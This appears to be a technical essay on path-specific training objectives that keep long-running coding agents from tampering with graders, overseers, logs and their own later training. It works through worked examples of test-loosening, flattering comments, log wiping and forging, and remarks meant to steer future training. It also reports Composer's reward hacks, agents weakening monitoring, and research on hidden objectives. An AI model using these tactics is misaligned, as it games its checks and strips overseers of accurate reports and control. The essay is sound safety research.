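Developers can begin by listing what persists after an episode. If they compare the machine's disk before and after a few trial runs, they will find most of it: code, tests, notes, installed packages and any jobs the agent scheduled to run later. The comparison misses what the reviewer remembers and anything the agent left elsewhere, such as posts on outside websites.

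Next, developers work backwards from the rewards and list what the graders, overseers and training updates use. The grading program runs the tests on the code, and the tests use the installed packages. The reviewer reads the issue tracker and the agent's weekly summary. The training update depends on the session log, the grades and the rule that decides which sessions to keep. A persistent object belongs in the graph if a grader, overseer or training update uses it, directly or indirectly. Otherwise, no path leads from the object to a reward, and developers can leave it out.

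Some objects have two roles. The test suite shows the next programmer how the payment code should behave, and it also determines the agent's grade. The memory folder holds notes for later instances of the agent, and it also becomes a source of training data if the logging program copies it. The reviewer judges the work and also answers questions about what the team wants. Developers need to split such an object into two nodes if the agent should get credit for affecting one role but not the other.

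It is better to split an object in two than to draw two nodes for it, because two nodes for one file would always have the same value and nobody could find out what happens when only one of them changes. Splitting the object also removes the unwanted influence itself, along with its arrow in the graph. For example, the agent can keep its own tests next to the code, while the grading program uses a copy stored where the agent can't write. The notes can go in a folder that the logging program skips. One person can answer the agent's questions and another can grade the result.

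When developers unroll the graph over time, they need a new node for the tests at every grading, for the weights at every update and for the reviewer's opinion at every review. If the grading program ran every night but the graph had only one node per variable per week, an edit to the tests on Tuesday could raise Wednesday's grade without any arrow showing it.

Developers can now mark each arrow as allowed or blocked, depending on which effects they consider legitimate. They also have to decide how to treat effects they forgot to draw. If they restore the original tests before the second episode and leave the rest of the machine as it is, any forgotten channel counts as allowed. An agent that schedules a nightly job to overwrite the test results would then earn 0.6 and then 1.0, which is 1.0 more than doing nothing and beats the refactor's 0.9. If developers instead start the second episode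 on a clean machine and copy over only the code and the notes, any forgotten channel counts as blocked. The scheduled job disappears, and the value of setting it up falls to 0.3. However, the agent also gets no credit for useful effects that developers forgot to draw, such as installing a package that speeds up the build.

Each blocked variable needs a comparison case, which is harder to choose for long tasks. In a comparison where the agent does nothing for three weeks, a colleague would probably have started the refactor and changed the tests. Developers can avoid this by starting a new comparison each week from the state the agent has reached, but any test the agent loosened in the first week then becomes part of the second week's comparison. For the tests, a safer comparison is one copy from before the task, plus the changes the team had already scheduled.

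The finished plan for the coding agent might look like this:

| Variable after splitting | What uses it later | Arrow from the agent's action | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code and the agent's own tests | Grading program, users, later instances | Allowed | Not needed |
| Grading tests | Grading program | Blocked | Copy from before the task, plus scheduled changes |
| Working notes | Later instances | Allowed | Not needed |
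| Packages and scheduled jobs | Anything that runs on the machine | Blocked | A clean machine |
| Reviewer's verdict on this week's work | This week's grade | Allowed | Not needed |
| Reviewer's general opinion | Later grades | Blocked | A reviewer who hasn't seen earlier weeks |
| Session log and later weights | Training update, later actions | Blocked | A trusted agent's log and a forecast of the update |

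The agent can't see some of these variables. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers can still compute the objective if they can observe those variables, though this may be hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

### Testing the graph by changing things

An arrow means that changing one variable can change another, and a missing arrow means that it can't. Developers can test both claims by experiment. Suppose the graph has no direct arrow from the notes to the grade. Developers can swap in different notes, keep the code and the later agent's actions the same, and grade again. If the grade changes, the graph is missing that arrow.

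Developers should try this in more than one setting. Swapping intact tests for loose ones raises the second grade from 0.3 to 1.0 when the code is old, but only from 0.9 to 1.0 when the agent has refactored it. Developers who tried it only on refactored code might conclude that loosening the tests hardly affects the grade.

Detecting a weak arrow takes many runs. Suppose grades vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and developers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. By a common rule of thumb, they need 16 × (0.1/0.05)² = 64 runs with the change and 64 without it. That is practical for a ten-minute task, but not for a week of work that people have to review.

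Developers can also test the reward calculation. They can loosen a test by hand and check that the path-specific reward stays the same. In a sandbox, they can make loose tests worth 100 instead of 1.0, train a fresh copy of the agent, and see whether it edits the tests more often. The path-specific value of loosening is 0.3 in both cases, so a clear change in behaviour would suggest that a path is still open.

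### Shared files and parallel instances

Several people and agents write to the repository and the memory folder. Version control records who changed a line but not what led them to do it. If the agent posts that a test is unreliable and a colleague then deletes the test, the change is recorded under the colleague's name even though the agent caused it. So developers can't block the path by discarding only the agent's edits. Agents may also communicate through channels that no developer would list. In September 2026, the news site CTech reported that OpenAI had admitted that its agents had been using wiki sites as improvised message boards.

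The number of agents can also make the graph hard to draw. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A graph with an arrow from every agent to every other would need about 900 million arrows. If the agents influence each other only through shared objects, developers can instead draw each object as a node, with one arrow from each agent to the object and one back to the agent. This takes about 60,000 arrows per object.

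Parallel instances also complicate the comparison case. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work in different parts of the repository, and the second copy loosens the shared tests. If developers evaluate the first copy by replacing only its action with doing nothing, the comparison run still contains the loosened tests, and the second episode's reward is 1.0 whatever the first copy writes. The quick patch is then worth 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.3 = 0.5 and the refactor only 0.3, so training favours the patch. If every copy does nothing in the comparison run, the tests stay intact and the refactor is worth 0.9 again. A comparison case for several instances therefore has to replace all of their actions.

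### Training on live user sessions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on its users' sessions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the updated model on benchmarks and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, a three-week task would span about a hundred updates, so the model that finished the task would differ from the one that started it.

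In a test against the previous version, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An edit may persist because it is good, because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it, or because other code now depends on it. A company that rewarded persistence directly would reward all three, so its graph would need a separate path for each.

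The team found two cases of reward hacking. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to write broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. A real attempt then has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success, so a broken command scores higher whenever *p* is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples. In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

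In both tricks, the model influenced whether there would be anything to grade, without touching the grading program. Developers can easily omit this variable when they list only files and people, so the rule for keeping or discarding a session needs its own node.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. It is persuasive for failures that users can see, but less so for an edit that looks fine and causes trouble months later. Cursor expects Composer to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. Users will then judge less often, and each judgement will cover more of the agent's choices.

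### Diagrams drawn by a language model

If developers can't list every variable in advance, a language model might list them during the task. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models functions for adding nodes and arrows to a causal influence diagram. The model draws a diagram from the user's instruction and the available actions, and a program checks it for faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. The agent receives the diagram as text and has to reason about the consequences before it acts. The model may revise the diagram after each step.

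The researchers used three benchmarks to compare this with safety prompts from earlier work. One covers agents that operate phones, one covers agents that run risky code, and one contains openly harmful requests. The table shows the share of dangerous tasks that agents using GPT-4o refused.

| Benchmark | Earlier safety prompt | Diagram, never revised | Diagram, revised during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
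| MobileSafetyBench (phones) | about 26% | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| RedCode-Exec (risky code) | 30.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | about 74% | 85.2% | 86.9% |

Revising the diagram made a large difference only on the phone tasks, where some of the dangers appear after the agent has started. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. Only the revised diagram included this. On the other two benchmarks, the danger is usually visible in the request. The phone result comes from only 35 dangerous tasks, but it suggests that a diagram drawn at the start of open-ended work can miss a lot. Revision also raised the share of harmless phone tasks that agents completed, from 48.6% to 60.0%.

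The method roughly triples the cost of each action, and it can produce an incorrect diagram. In ten phone tasks where a message or post contained hidden malicious instructions, GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven with the diagram and in one without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted them in only one with the diagram, and Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B had added incorrect nodes in response to the malicious text. The checking program can't catch such errors because an incorrect diagram can still be well formed.

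Causal Influence Prompting changes what the agent reads, not how it is trained. If developers used such a diagram to compute rewards, the agent would have an incentive to influence the diagram, because keeping an arrow out could let it earn reward along the missing path. A separate model should therefore draw the diagram, and developers should finalize it for each action before the agent takes that action. They can add newly discovered paths for later actions.

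### Joining smaller diagrams

Another way to handle a long task is to draw a small diagram for each part and connect them. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, define how to do this for a single agent. Their models can have open inputs, which are variables with no equation or probability distribution of their own. One model's outputs can supply another model's inputs, and they call these shared variables the bridge.

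Their first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Only the consumer's savings link the first period to the second. But if people who spend a lot get used to it and later enjoy the same spending less, first-period spending affects later satisfaction both by leaving less money and by raising expectations. The link between the periods must then include past spending as well as savings.

The coding agent's bridge has to grow for the same reason. The code would be enough if the agent's first week affected the second only through the code. Once the agent can also change tests, notes and opinions, the bridge must include those too. Developers can check for omissions by comparing two first weeks that end with the same values on the bridge. The bridge is missing something if the same later actions earn different rewards on average after those two weeks.

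Splitting a model can also make it much faster to find the best policy, because one can solve the later part first for each value of the bridge. With 1,000 possible policies in each of two weeks, searching every combination means checking a million cases. If the bridge has ten possible values, Benthall and Lujan's method checks about 1,000 × 10 + 1,000 = 11,000. With three bridge variables of ten values each, it checks about a million again.

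They guarantee this shortcut if the bridge adds no information about the later reward once we know what the later decision-maker observed and did. The coding agent can break this condition by loosening tests that the second week's agent can't see. The best choice in the second week then depends on how likely the first week's agent is to have tampered, so developers can't analyse the second week on its own. They can still join the two diagrams, but they have to analyse them together.

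Benthall and Lujan also treat memory as a variable. Standard models of a partly hidden world usually assume that an agent retains everything relevant from its past observations. In one of their examples, the agent decides how accurately to remember and pays for that accuracy. Treating memory this way suits a language-model agent, whose only record of last week may be the memory folder. However, their examples come from economics, and the equations are given in advance. They leave models with several agents to future work.

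### The missing experiment

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no language-model agent trained on a full path-specific objective, with allowed and blocked arrows and a comparison case. The closest method is MONA, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used to train a language model, but it doesn't require a list of blocked variables or a comparison case. Meng's replays provide comparisons between actions, and Causal Influence Prompting provides a graph. Nobody has yet shown that these parts work together, or measured how much useful lasting work such an agent would still do.

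### An agent whose job is AI research

The hardest graph to draw is for an agent that builds AI models, because its job is to change later weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides this work into research and engineering, and the engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training.

This case now occurs in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and that Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. In November, the nonprofit METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier,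 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Suppose the coding agent's task is to improve the program that selects training data for its next version. The intended path is Action 1 → Selection program → Weights 2 → Skill → Reward 2. If the next version also helps to grade the agent's work, there is a second path, Action 1 → Selection program → Weights 2 → Leniency → Reward 2. Both paths run through the same weights, so, as with the agent that wrote training data, developers can neither block every path through the weights nor allow them all.

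One model may serve as the product, the research assistant, the grader and the monitor, but developers can split these roles here too. They can keep an older model, which the agent has no part in training, to grade and monitor the agent's work. Leniency in the new model then cannot affect the agent's reward. But the older model falls further behind the work it has to judge, so developers must eventually replace it, and people or an independently trained model must approve the replacement.

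For the intended path, developers can again reward the agent for how well a small trial model performs on tasks that the agent can't see or edit. But some effects of a data set appear only at full scale, and a reward based on the full model would arrive much later and reflect the combined work of thousands of agents. For those effects, developers would have to rely on an overseer's judgement of the proposal before training begins, as in MONA.

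Splitting can't separate every pair of effects. A model that becomes better at programming also becomes better at finding weaknesses in tests, and developers can't store the two abilities separately. Even if they don't reward the second, they will get some of it with the first.

An AI research agent may also work on the systems that oversee it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, The Straits Times). An ordinary coding task should therefore run without write access to the monitor, which removes the actual influence represented by the graph's arrow from the agent's actions to the monitor.

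That solution isn't available when the agent's task is to work on the monitor itself. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. An agent asked to reduce false alarms there would help decide which transcripts people see, about one in every 2,000 flagged. Developers could reward it for sorting a hidden set of transcripts that people have already labelled, half of them harmless and half not. They would also need to check the agent's own transcripts with a monitor it had never worked on.

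## How the method fails, with a wrong graph and with a right one

The proof that an agent gains nothing by tampering applies to the graph its developers drew, which may not match the real training system. If they overlook an arrow or group the wrong objects together, the coding agent may again do best by tampering, or it may stop doing lasting work. Even with a correct graph, an agent with no incentive to influence its overseer or its logs can still damage them.

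### Grouping the tests with the code

The coding agent's tests are in the same repository as the code, so developers might treat the whole repository as one variable. They would then have to either allow all of its effects on the second episode or block them all. The table gives each action's path-specific value, again with doing nothing as the comparison case.

| Action in episode 1 | Correct graph | Whole repository allowed | Whole repository blocked |
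|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Lasting refactor | **0.9** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Loosen the checker | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0.3 |

If developers allow the whole repository, the loosened tests count as an improvement to it. Loosening them earns 1.6 over the two episodes, which is 1.0 more than doing nothing and beats the refactor's 0.9. If developers block the whole repository, the second episode runs on the old code and the old tests whatever the agent did. Neither tampering nor lasting work then earns anything, so the patch wins with 0.5.

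Developers will probably notice the second mistake sooner, because an agent that only writes quick patches is visibly disappointing, while one that loosens its tests gets excellent grades. The danger is that they then correct this mistake by allowing the whole repository.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. The method worked in one, but in the other, blocking a path also removed the task. In the game where it worked, an agent is strong nine times out of ten and can defend or retreat. Another player sees this move and wants to attack only a weak agent. The agent earns 2 if it avoids an attack and 1 if its move suits its strength, which means defending when strong and retreating when weak. An ordinary agent always defends, so the other player assumes it is strong and never attacks.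 The ordinary agent earns 2.9 on average, against 2.8 for an honest one. The researchers cut the path from the agent's move to the other player's decision, which left only the reward for a suitable move, and the agent became honest.

In the other game, the agent sees a number and sends a report, and the other player bets on the number. The agent usually earns reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. All of its reward comes through the other player's decision, so when the objective cut that path, every policy was equally good and the agent learned nothing. An objective that prevents deception by cutting this path also stops the agent from learning to teach or persuade someone honestly.

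### Leaving out an arrow

Suppose the developers know that a favourable opinion can raise the second grade, so they keep the agent's messages from the overseer who gives that grade, but they don't realise that this overseer reads the comments in the code. The agent can write the quick patch and add comments that praise its own thoroughness. Writing the comments takes a little time, which lowers the first grade from 0.8 to 0.75, but the impressed overseer raises the second from 0.3 to 0.8. The patch with flattering comments is worth 0.75 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.95, more than the refactor. If the developers had drawn the arrow from the code to the opinion and blocked it, the same action would be worth 0.45, less than the plain patch.

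An unnecessary arrow does much less harm. If developers draw and block an influence that doesn't exist, the variable takes the same value in the real run and the comparison run, so the objective stays the same. They have only wasted the effort of estimating that value. Developers who are unsure whether an influence exists should therefore draw the arrow.

Developers can also leave parts of the training system out of the graph. Many systems combine an actor, which picks actions, with a critic, which learns to predict each action's reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an actor behaves as if it had a control incentive on the state of the world, although a graph with the actor as the only agent shows none. Suppose developers switch the coding agent to path-specific rewards but keep a critic that learned from the raw grades. The critic still predicts a reward of 1.6 for loosening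 the checker and 1.5 for the refactor, so the actor learns to loosen the checker until the critic has adjusted to the new rewards.

Some influences start from an agent's policy rather than its actions. Carey notes that when others observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the policies can affect each other along paths missing from the original graph. For example, an overseer who hears that the agent has no incentive to tamper may stop checking for tampering.

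### Comparing with the wrong run

A poor comparison case distorts the objective even if every arrow in the graph is right. Suppose an older model supplies the comparison run, and it breaks the test suite in a fraction *q* of its runs, so that the tests accept anything. Before the comparison run's own total is subtracted, the refactor scores 1.5 + 0.1*q* and the quick patch scores 1.1 + 0.7*q*. The patch scores higher than the refactor once *q* exceeds two thirds, because good code gains little extra reward when the tests are usually broken.

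Loosening the checker scores 0.9 + 0.7*q*, which is 0.2 less than the patch for every *q*. A bad choice of comparison run leads to worse work but doesn't reward tampering, as long as the run doesn't depend on the action being judged.

Developers can also use the comparison value in one part of the calculation and forget it in another. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. An AI that scores outcomes by his original preferences will do this, because two units is what he originally wanted. By his new preferences, the same outcome scores −5.

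Freezing Charlie's preferences only in the score left open a path from the AI's action, through his actual preferences, to how much he drinks. A full path-specific objective would also use the frozen preferences to determine how much he drinks. In that calculation, Charlie would drink one unit whatever the AI told him, so the AI would gain nothing by worrying him.

### No reason to tamper and no reason to take care

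Now suppose the graph and the comparison case are both correct. The coding agent can do the refactor in two ways. One keeps the logs that its overseers read and earns 0.59 in the first episode. The other wipes the logs to free disk space, which lets the agent finish slightly faster and earn 0.60. Both earn 0.9 in the second episode, so their path-specific values are 0.89 and 0.90, and the agent wipes the logs. It would do the same if nobody ever read them, so it isn't trying to hide anything.

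Ordinary training might have prevented the agent from wiping its logs. Suppose overseers take 0.1 off the second grade of an agent whose logs are missing. Wiping them then earns 1.40 in total and keeping them earns 1.49, so an ordinary agent would keep them. The path-specific objective ignores the lower grade because it results from the path through the logs, which the developers blocked. Blocking a path through a variable removes the agent's reasons to protect that variable as well as its reasons to corrupt it.

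*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has a similar example in which a recommender can show news or clickbait. The user likes clickbait at first but becomes disillusioned after seeing it. If the reward follows the user's preferences as they change, the best recommender shows this user news at every step except the last. If the reward uses only the user's initial preferences, the best recommender always shows clickbait, because the later disillusionment no longer lowers its reward.

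Research on shutting down AI systems has found the same limitation. Carey calls a person vigilant if they tell an agent to stop whenever they should expect more harm from letting it continue than from stopping it. He proves that an agent does no harm on average if it obeys instructions to stop, ensures that the person is vigilant, and can stop without doing harm. Causal indifference gives an agent no reason to influence the instruction, but it also gives it no reason to keep the person properly informed. If overseers rely on logs to decide when to stop the coding agent, wiping the logs can leave them unable to tell when they should, even though the agent would still obey an instruction to stop.

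### Impact incentives

A control incentive covers only influence that brings the agent utility, so it doesn't cover the wiped logs. Carey therefore defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which compares a variable under optimal behaviour with the same variable under some baseline policy π′. One also has to choose a way to measure distance, δ, and a threshold *c* above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable *W* if every optimal policy π satisfies

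$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\epsilon),\,W^{\pi'}(\epsilon)\right)\right] > c$$

for some background conditions ε. Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value that *W* takes when the agent follows π.

In the logs example, the baseline is doing nothing, and the distance is 1 if the logs are gone and 0 if they are intact. The only optimal policy wipes the logs, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If both versions of the refactor earned 0.60, one optimal policy would keep the logs, so by this definition there would be no impact incentive, even though training could still produce an agent that wipes them.

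The graphical test for impact incentives is also broader than the one for control incentives. A control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through *W* to a utility node. An impact incentive is possible whenever the decision has one directed path to *W* and another to a utility node, even if *W* does not affect utility.

The proof is much like the earlier one. If no path leads from the decision to *W*, *W* is the same under every policy. If no path leads from the decision to a utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both paths exist, we can let each variable along them copy the decision, which is 0 or 1. The optimal policy then picks 1, and a baseline that always picks 0 gives *W* a different value.

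A path-specific objective replaces the logs only in the reward calculation. The agent's action still affects the real logs, so an impact incentive on them remains possible. The same is true of nearly everything else a capable agent can affect. The graph can therefore rule out very few impact incentives, and developers have to measure what the agent does.

### When two variables change together

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, found a case where an agent may keep steering a blocked variable as if nobody had blocked it. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to sell more expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with an impressive weapon comes to overrate that weapon and buys it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the developers predict purchases using each player's original ranking of the weapons. The developers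 still let the match influence purchases through what the player learns about the game.

This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that is no better. Both matches teach the player to use a sword, so the system can work out that a player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper one, and it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which players use differently. A match against the mace changes both the player's ranking and the player's skills:

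| Opponent's weapon | Skills learned | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Weapons equal | Sword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | Mace |
| Mace, in the developers' calculation | Mace | Weapons equal | Never observed |

The system needs a prediction for the third row, but its data contain only the first two. In one model that fits the data, players buy the weapon they rank highest, so the model predicts a sword. In another, they buy the weapon they have learned to use, so the model predicts a mace. If the system uses the second model, it keeps matching new players against the mace, as it did before the developers changed its objective.

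A large data set may contain a few players who fit the third row, but they are probably unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on what this artist did.

The framework's developers replied that the lack of a control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe, because the agent may still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The developers accepted that this point might involve subtleties.

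The right description depends on why players buy the mace. If they buy it because they have learned to use it, the prediction is right, and the changed ranking is a side effect. If they buy it because they overrate it, the prediction is wrong, and the system benefits from misleading them. The graph is correct in both cases, and the first two rows of data look the same.

The coding agent could exploit the same confusion. Suppose developers have now drawn the path from flattering comments to the overseer's opinion in their graph and blocked it, and they use a trained model to predict the second grade as if the overseer's opinion were neutral. In their records, flattering comments always came with an impressed overseer and a grade of 0.8. A model that attributes the high grades to the comments will still predict 0.8 when the opinion is neutral, so the commented patch is worth 0.95 again. Developers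 can separate the two causes by having someone with a neutral opinion, who knows to disregard self-praise, grade some of the commented code.

Blocking helps in simpler cases, as a commenter on the post showed with a website that suggests five articles in a row. Readers have a 50% chance of following each link to a cat article. Only 40% follow the first link to a panda article, but those who do become so interested that they follow every later panda link. Five panda articles get an average of 2 clicks and five cat articles about 0.97, so a system that counts every click shows pandas. If the prediction uses readers' original interests, the predicted average for pandas is only about 0.66 clicks, and the system shows cats. But if every available article changed readers' opinions, the site would change them whatever it showed.

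### Tastes that drift without an incentive

In the content recommender that Farquhar and colleagues simulated, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy and little added training time. The researchers ran 20 copies of the simulation for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Users' loyalty changed about as fast as under ordinary training, as the researchers intended, since they had not blocked it.

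However, users' tastes still drifted, and even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing users the topics they already like, whether or not it gains from the change in their tastes. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed learning at first, so tastes drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, so tastes ended up drifting more.

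The difference in drift between ordinary and path-specific training estimates how much the incentive contributed. The remaining drift is evidence that tastes in this simulation are not stable, meaning that they can drift even when the agent isn't rewarded for changing them. But the researchers built this in by assuming that people grow fonder of whatever they see, so we can't use the experiment to judge how stable real people's tastes are. They also couldn't score how harmful the drift was, because they didn't know which tastes would have been desirable.

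Tests with weak or random agents can make a variable look more stable than it is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. In their analysis, the danger comes from competence at pursuing the wrong goal. A path-specific objective removes some wrong goals, but the side effects of an agent's other work can also grow with its skill, as they did in the recommender. Developers should therefore test stability with an agent as capable as the one they plan to use, and repeat the test whenever they replace that agent.

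### What tests can find

Developers can look for each of these failures in a different way:

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Tests grouped with the code | Loosen a test by hand and see whether the objective rises |
| Whole repository blocked | See whether code that later programmers find useful earns any credit |
| Missing arrow to the overseer | Rewrite the comments, leave the working code alone and grade again |
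| Poor comparison case | Recalculate with several comparison cases and see whether the best action changes |
| Two causes that change together | Create combinations that don't occur in the training data and grade them |
| Damage as a side effect | Compare the real state of the logs, tests and opinions with the comparison run |

These tests can reveal a problem, but passing them doesn't rule one out. If developers watch 300 runs and the agent never wipes the logs, they can be about 95% confident that it does so in no more than 1% of runs. At a 1% rate, 30,000 agents completing one run each could still wipe about 300 sets of logs. Developers are also unlikely to test for an influence they haven't thought of.

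Fixing the first five failures requires a better graph, comparison case or estimate. Side effects remain even when all three are correct, so developers have to add a penalty or a constraint to prevent them.

### What a penalty or a constraint costs

A penalty of more than 0.01 for wiping the logs would make the coding agent keep them. But the penalty also makes the agent's score depend on the state of the logs again. If the program that applies the penalty checks only whether the log files have the expected length, the agent can wipe the logs and fill the files with meaningless text. It loses 0.005 for doing this and scores 0.895, more than the 0.89 it would get for keeping the real logs. The agent had no reason to forge logs before developers added the penalty.

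The penalty also needs a baseline, which raises the same estimation problems as a comparison case. To avoid some of them, Carey suggests that developers compare how often each kind of log occurs under the two policies, rather than comparing the logs in one run with what they would have been in that same run under the other policy. Ordinary experiments can measure these frequencies because each run uses only one policy. But this comparison can miss harm that doesn't change the overall frequencies. If logs normally flag 10% of sessions as suspicious, an agent could remove the flags from the worst sessions and add as many to harmless ones without penalty.

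Sahbane and colleagues instead used a constraint method called shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. When training finds a policy that earns more reward, a program checks that policy for deception in every possible situation, and training adopts the policy only if it passes. In both games, the agent learned the best honest policy. Shielding forbids deceiving the other player but still lets the agent earn reward through honest influence, so the agent could do the task in the number game, where the path-specific agent had learned nothing.

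Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, a precise definition of what to forbid, and a program that can detect it. The check was feasible because the number game has only six situations and the researchers kept the other player's policy fixed. They suggest that larger problems might require checking a random sample of situations. If a policy deceives someone in one in 10,000 situations, a check of 1,000 random situations will miss it about 90% of the time. Repeatedly training against such a check could also favour policies whose deception is rare enough to pass.

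Developers can protect the logs more simply, by denying the agent permission to delete them. The agent then earns 0.59 instead of 0.60 in the first episode. Developers can't protect an overseer's trust or a user's tastes this way, because these change through the same work the agent is supposed to do.

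## Whether a model trained this way becomes indifferent to its future training

The calculations so far treat the coding agent as something that picks whichever action its objective ranks highest. A real agent is a neural network that training has adjusted, and it may have goals that the objective never mentioned. Developers who use a path-specific objective might hope for a model that doesn't care what later training does to it. That hope rests on four claims:

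1. The objective gives no credit for influencing later training.
2. Training finds a policy that does well on the objective.
3. The policy does well because the model has adopted the objective as its own goal.
4. The model keeps that goal outside training.

### What the updates depend on

The proof that the objective gives no credit for influencing training covers the graph the developers drew, but the training updates may depend on more than the graph shows. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit of work, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect updates to the policy. If training runs from January to July, this period is at most six months, because no update can depend on anything later.

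The incentivized episode can be longer than the intuitive one. For example, language models learn to predict one token at a time, but their training also favours computation at one token that helps with later tokens. Carlsmith argues that developers can find many such incentives by studying the details of the training process, and that they should also run experiments. Krueger and colleagues ran one such experiment using a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

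A comment on Carlsmith's report suggests defining the episode as everything that lies on a path from an action to its reward. This fits a path-specific objective better than a definition based on time alone, because the objective counts the second grade but not every way of raising it. Under this definition, the later code is part of the coding agent's episode and the later weights are not, although both exist at the same time.

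### Habits that cost little or nothing

Training may also fail to find the best policy. It reinforces only what the model tries, and it is slow to correct cheap mistakes. Suppose a model has a habit that it follows with probability *p*, and each time the habit costs it Δ in reward. The habit lowers the expected reward by *p*Δ. If θ is the log-odds of following the habit, the policy gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(-p\,\Delta\right) = -p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

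By this formula, a habit that lowers reward by 0.01 takes 50 times as long to fade as one that lowers it by 0.5. Developers can reply that they don't need a perfect policy. The refactor scores 0.4 higher than the quick patch on the path-specific objective, so the training signal in its favor is strong.

But a habit of influencing later training may not lower the agent's reward. Suppose the coding agent can add a remark to its log that makes the next version more likely to keep the agent's present goals. The path through the log is blocked, so the objective gives the remark no credit. If writing the remark takes no time, Δ is zero, and the expected update neither strengthens nor weakens the habit.

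The main gap in the argument is that an indifferent objective doesn't teach a model to influence later episodes, but also doesn't select against a model that wants to do so for some other reason. It selects against such a model only when acting on that desire lowers its current reward. If the remark took enough time to lower the first grade by 0.05, for example, training would slowly discourage it.

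An explicit penalty λ for such remarks would replace Δ with Δ + λ, so training would discourage even remarks that otherwise lose no reward. But, as with the forged logs, the agent would then gain by getting remarks past whatever detects them. And if the model never writes such a remark during training, *p* is zero and so is the gradient, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore can't remove a preference that the model doesn't act on in training.

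### Different goals behind the same behaviour

The least convincing claim is that a model does well because it has adopted the objective. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes how a model thinks but is not generally what the model ends up pursuing. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens the parts of it that recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away, and this doesn't require the agent to have a goal about reward.

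A model can come to pursue a high score, though. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the reward models used to score AI answers have certain biases. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high ratings. They had set out to build a model with a hidden objective, so the result shows that such a goal is possible but not how often ordinary training produces one.

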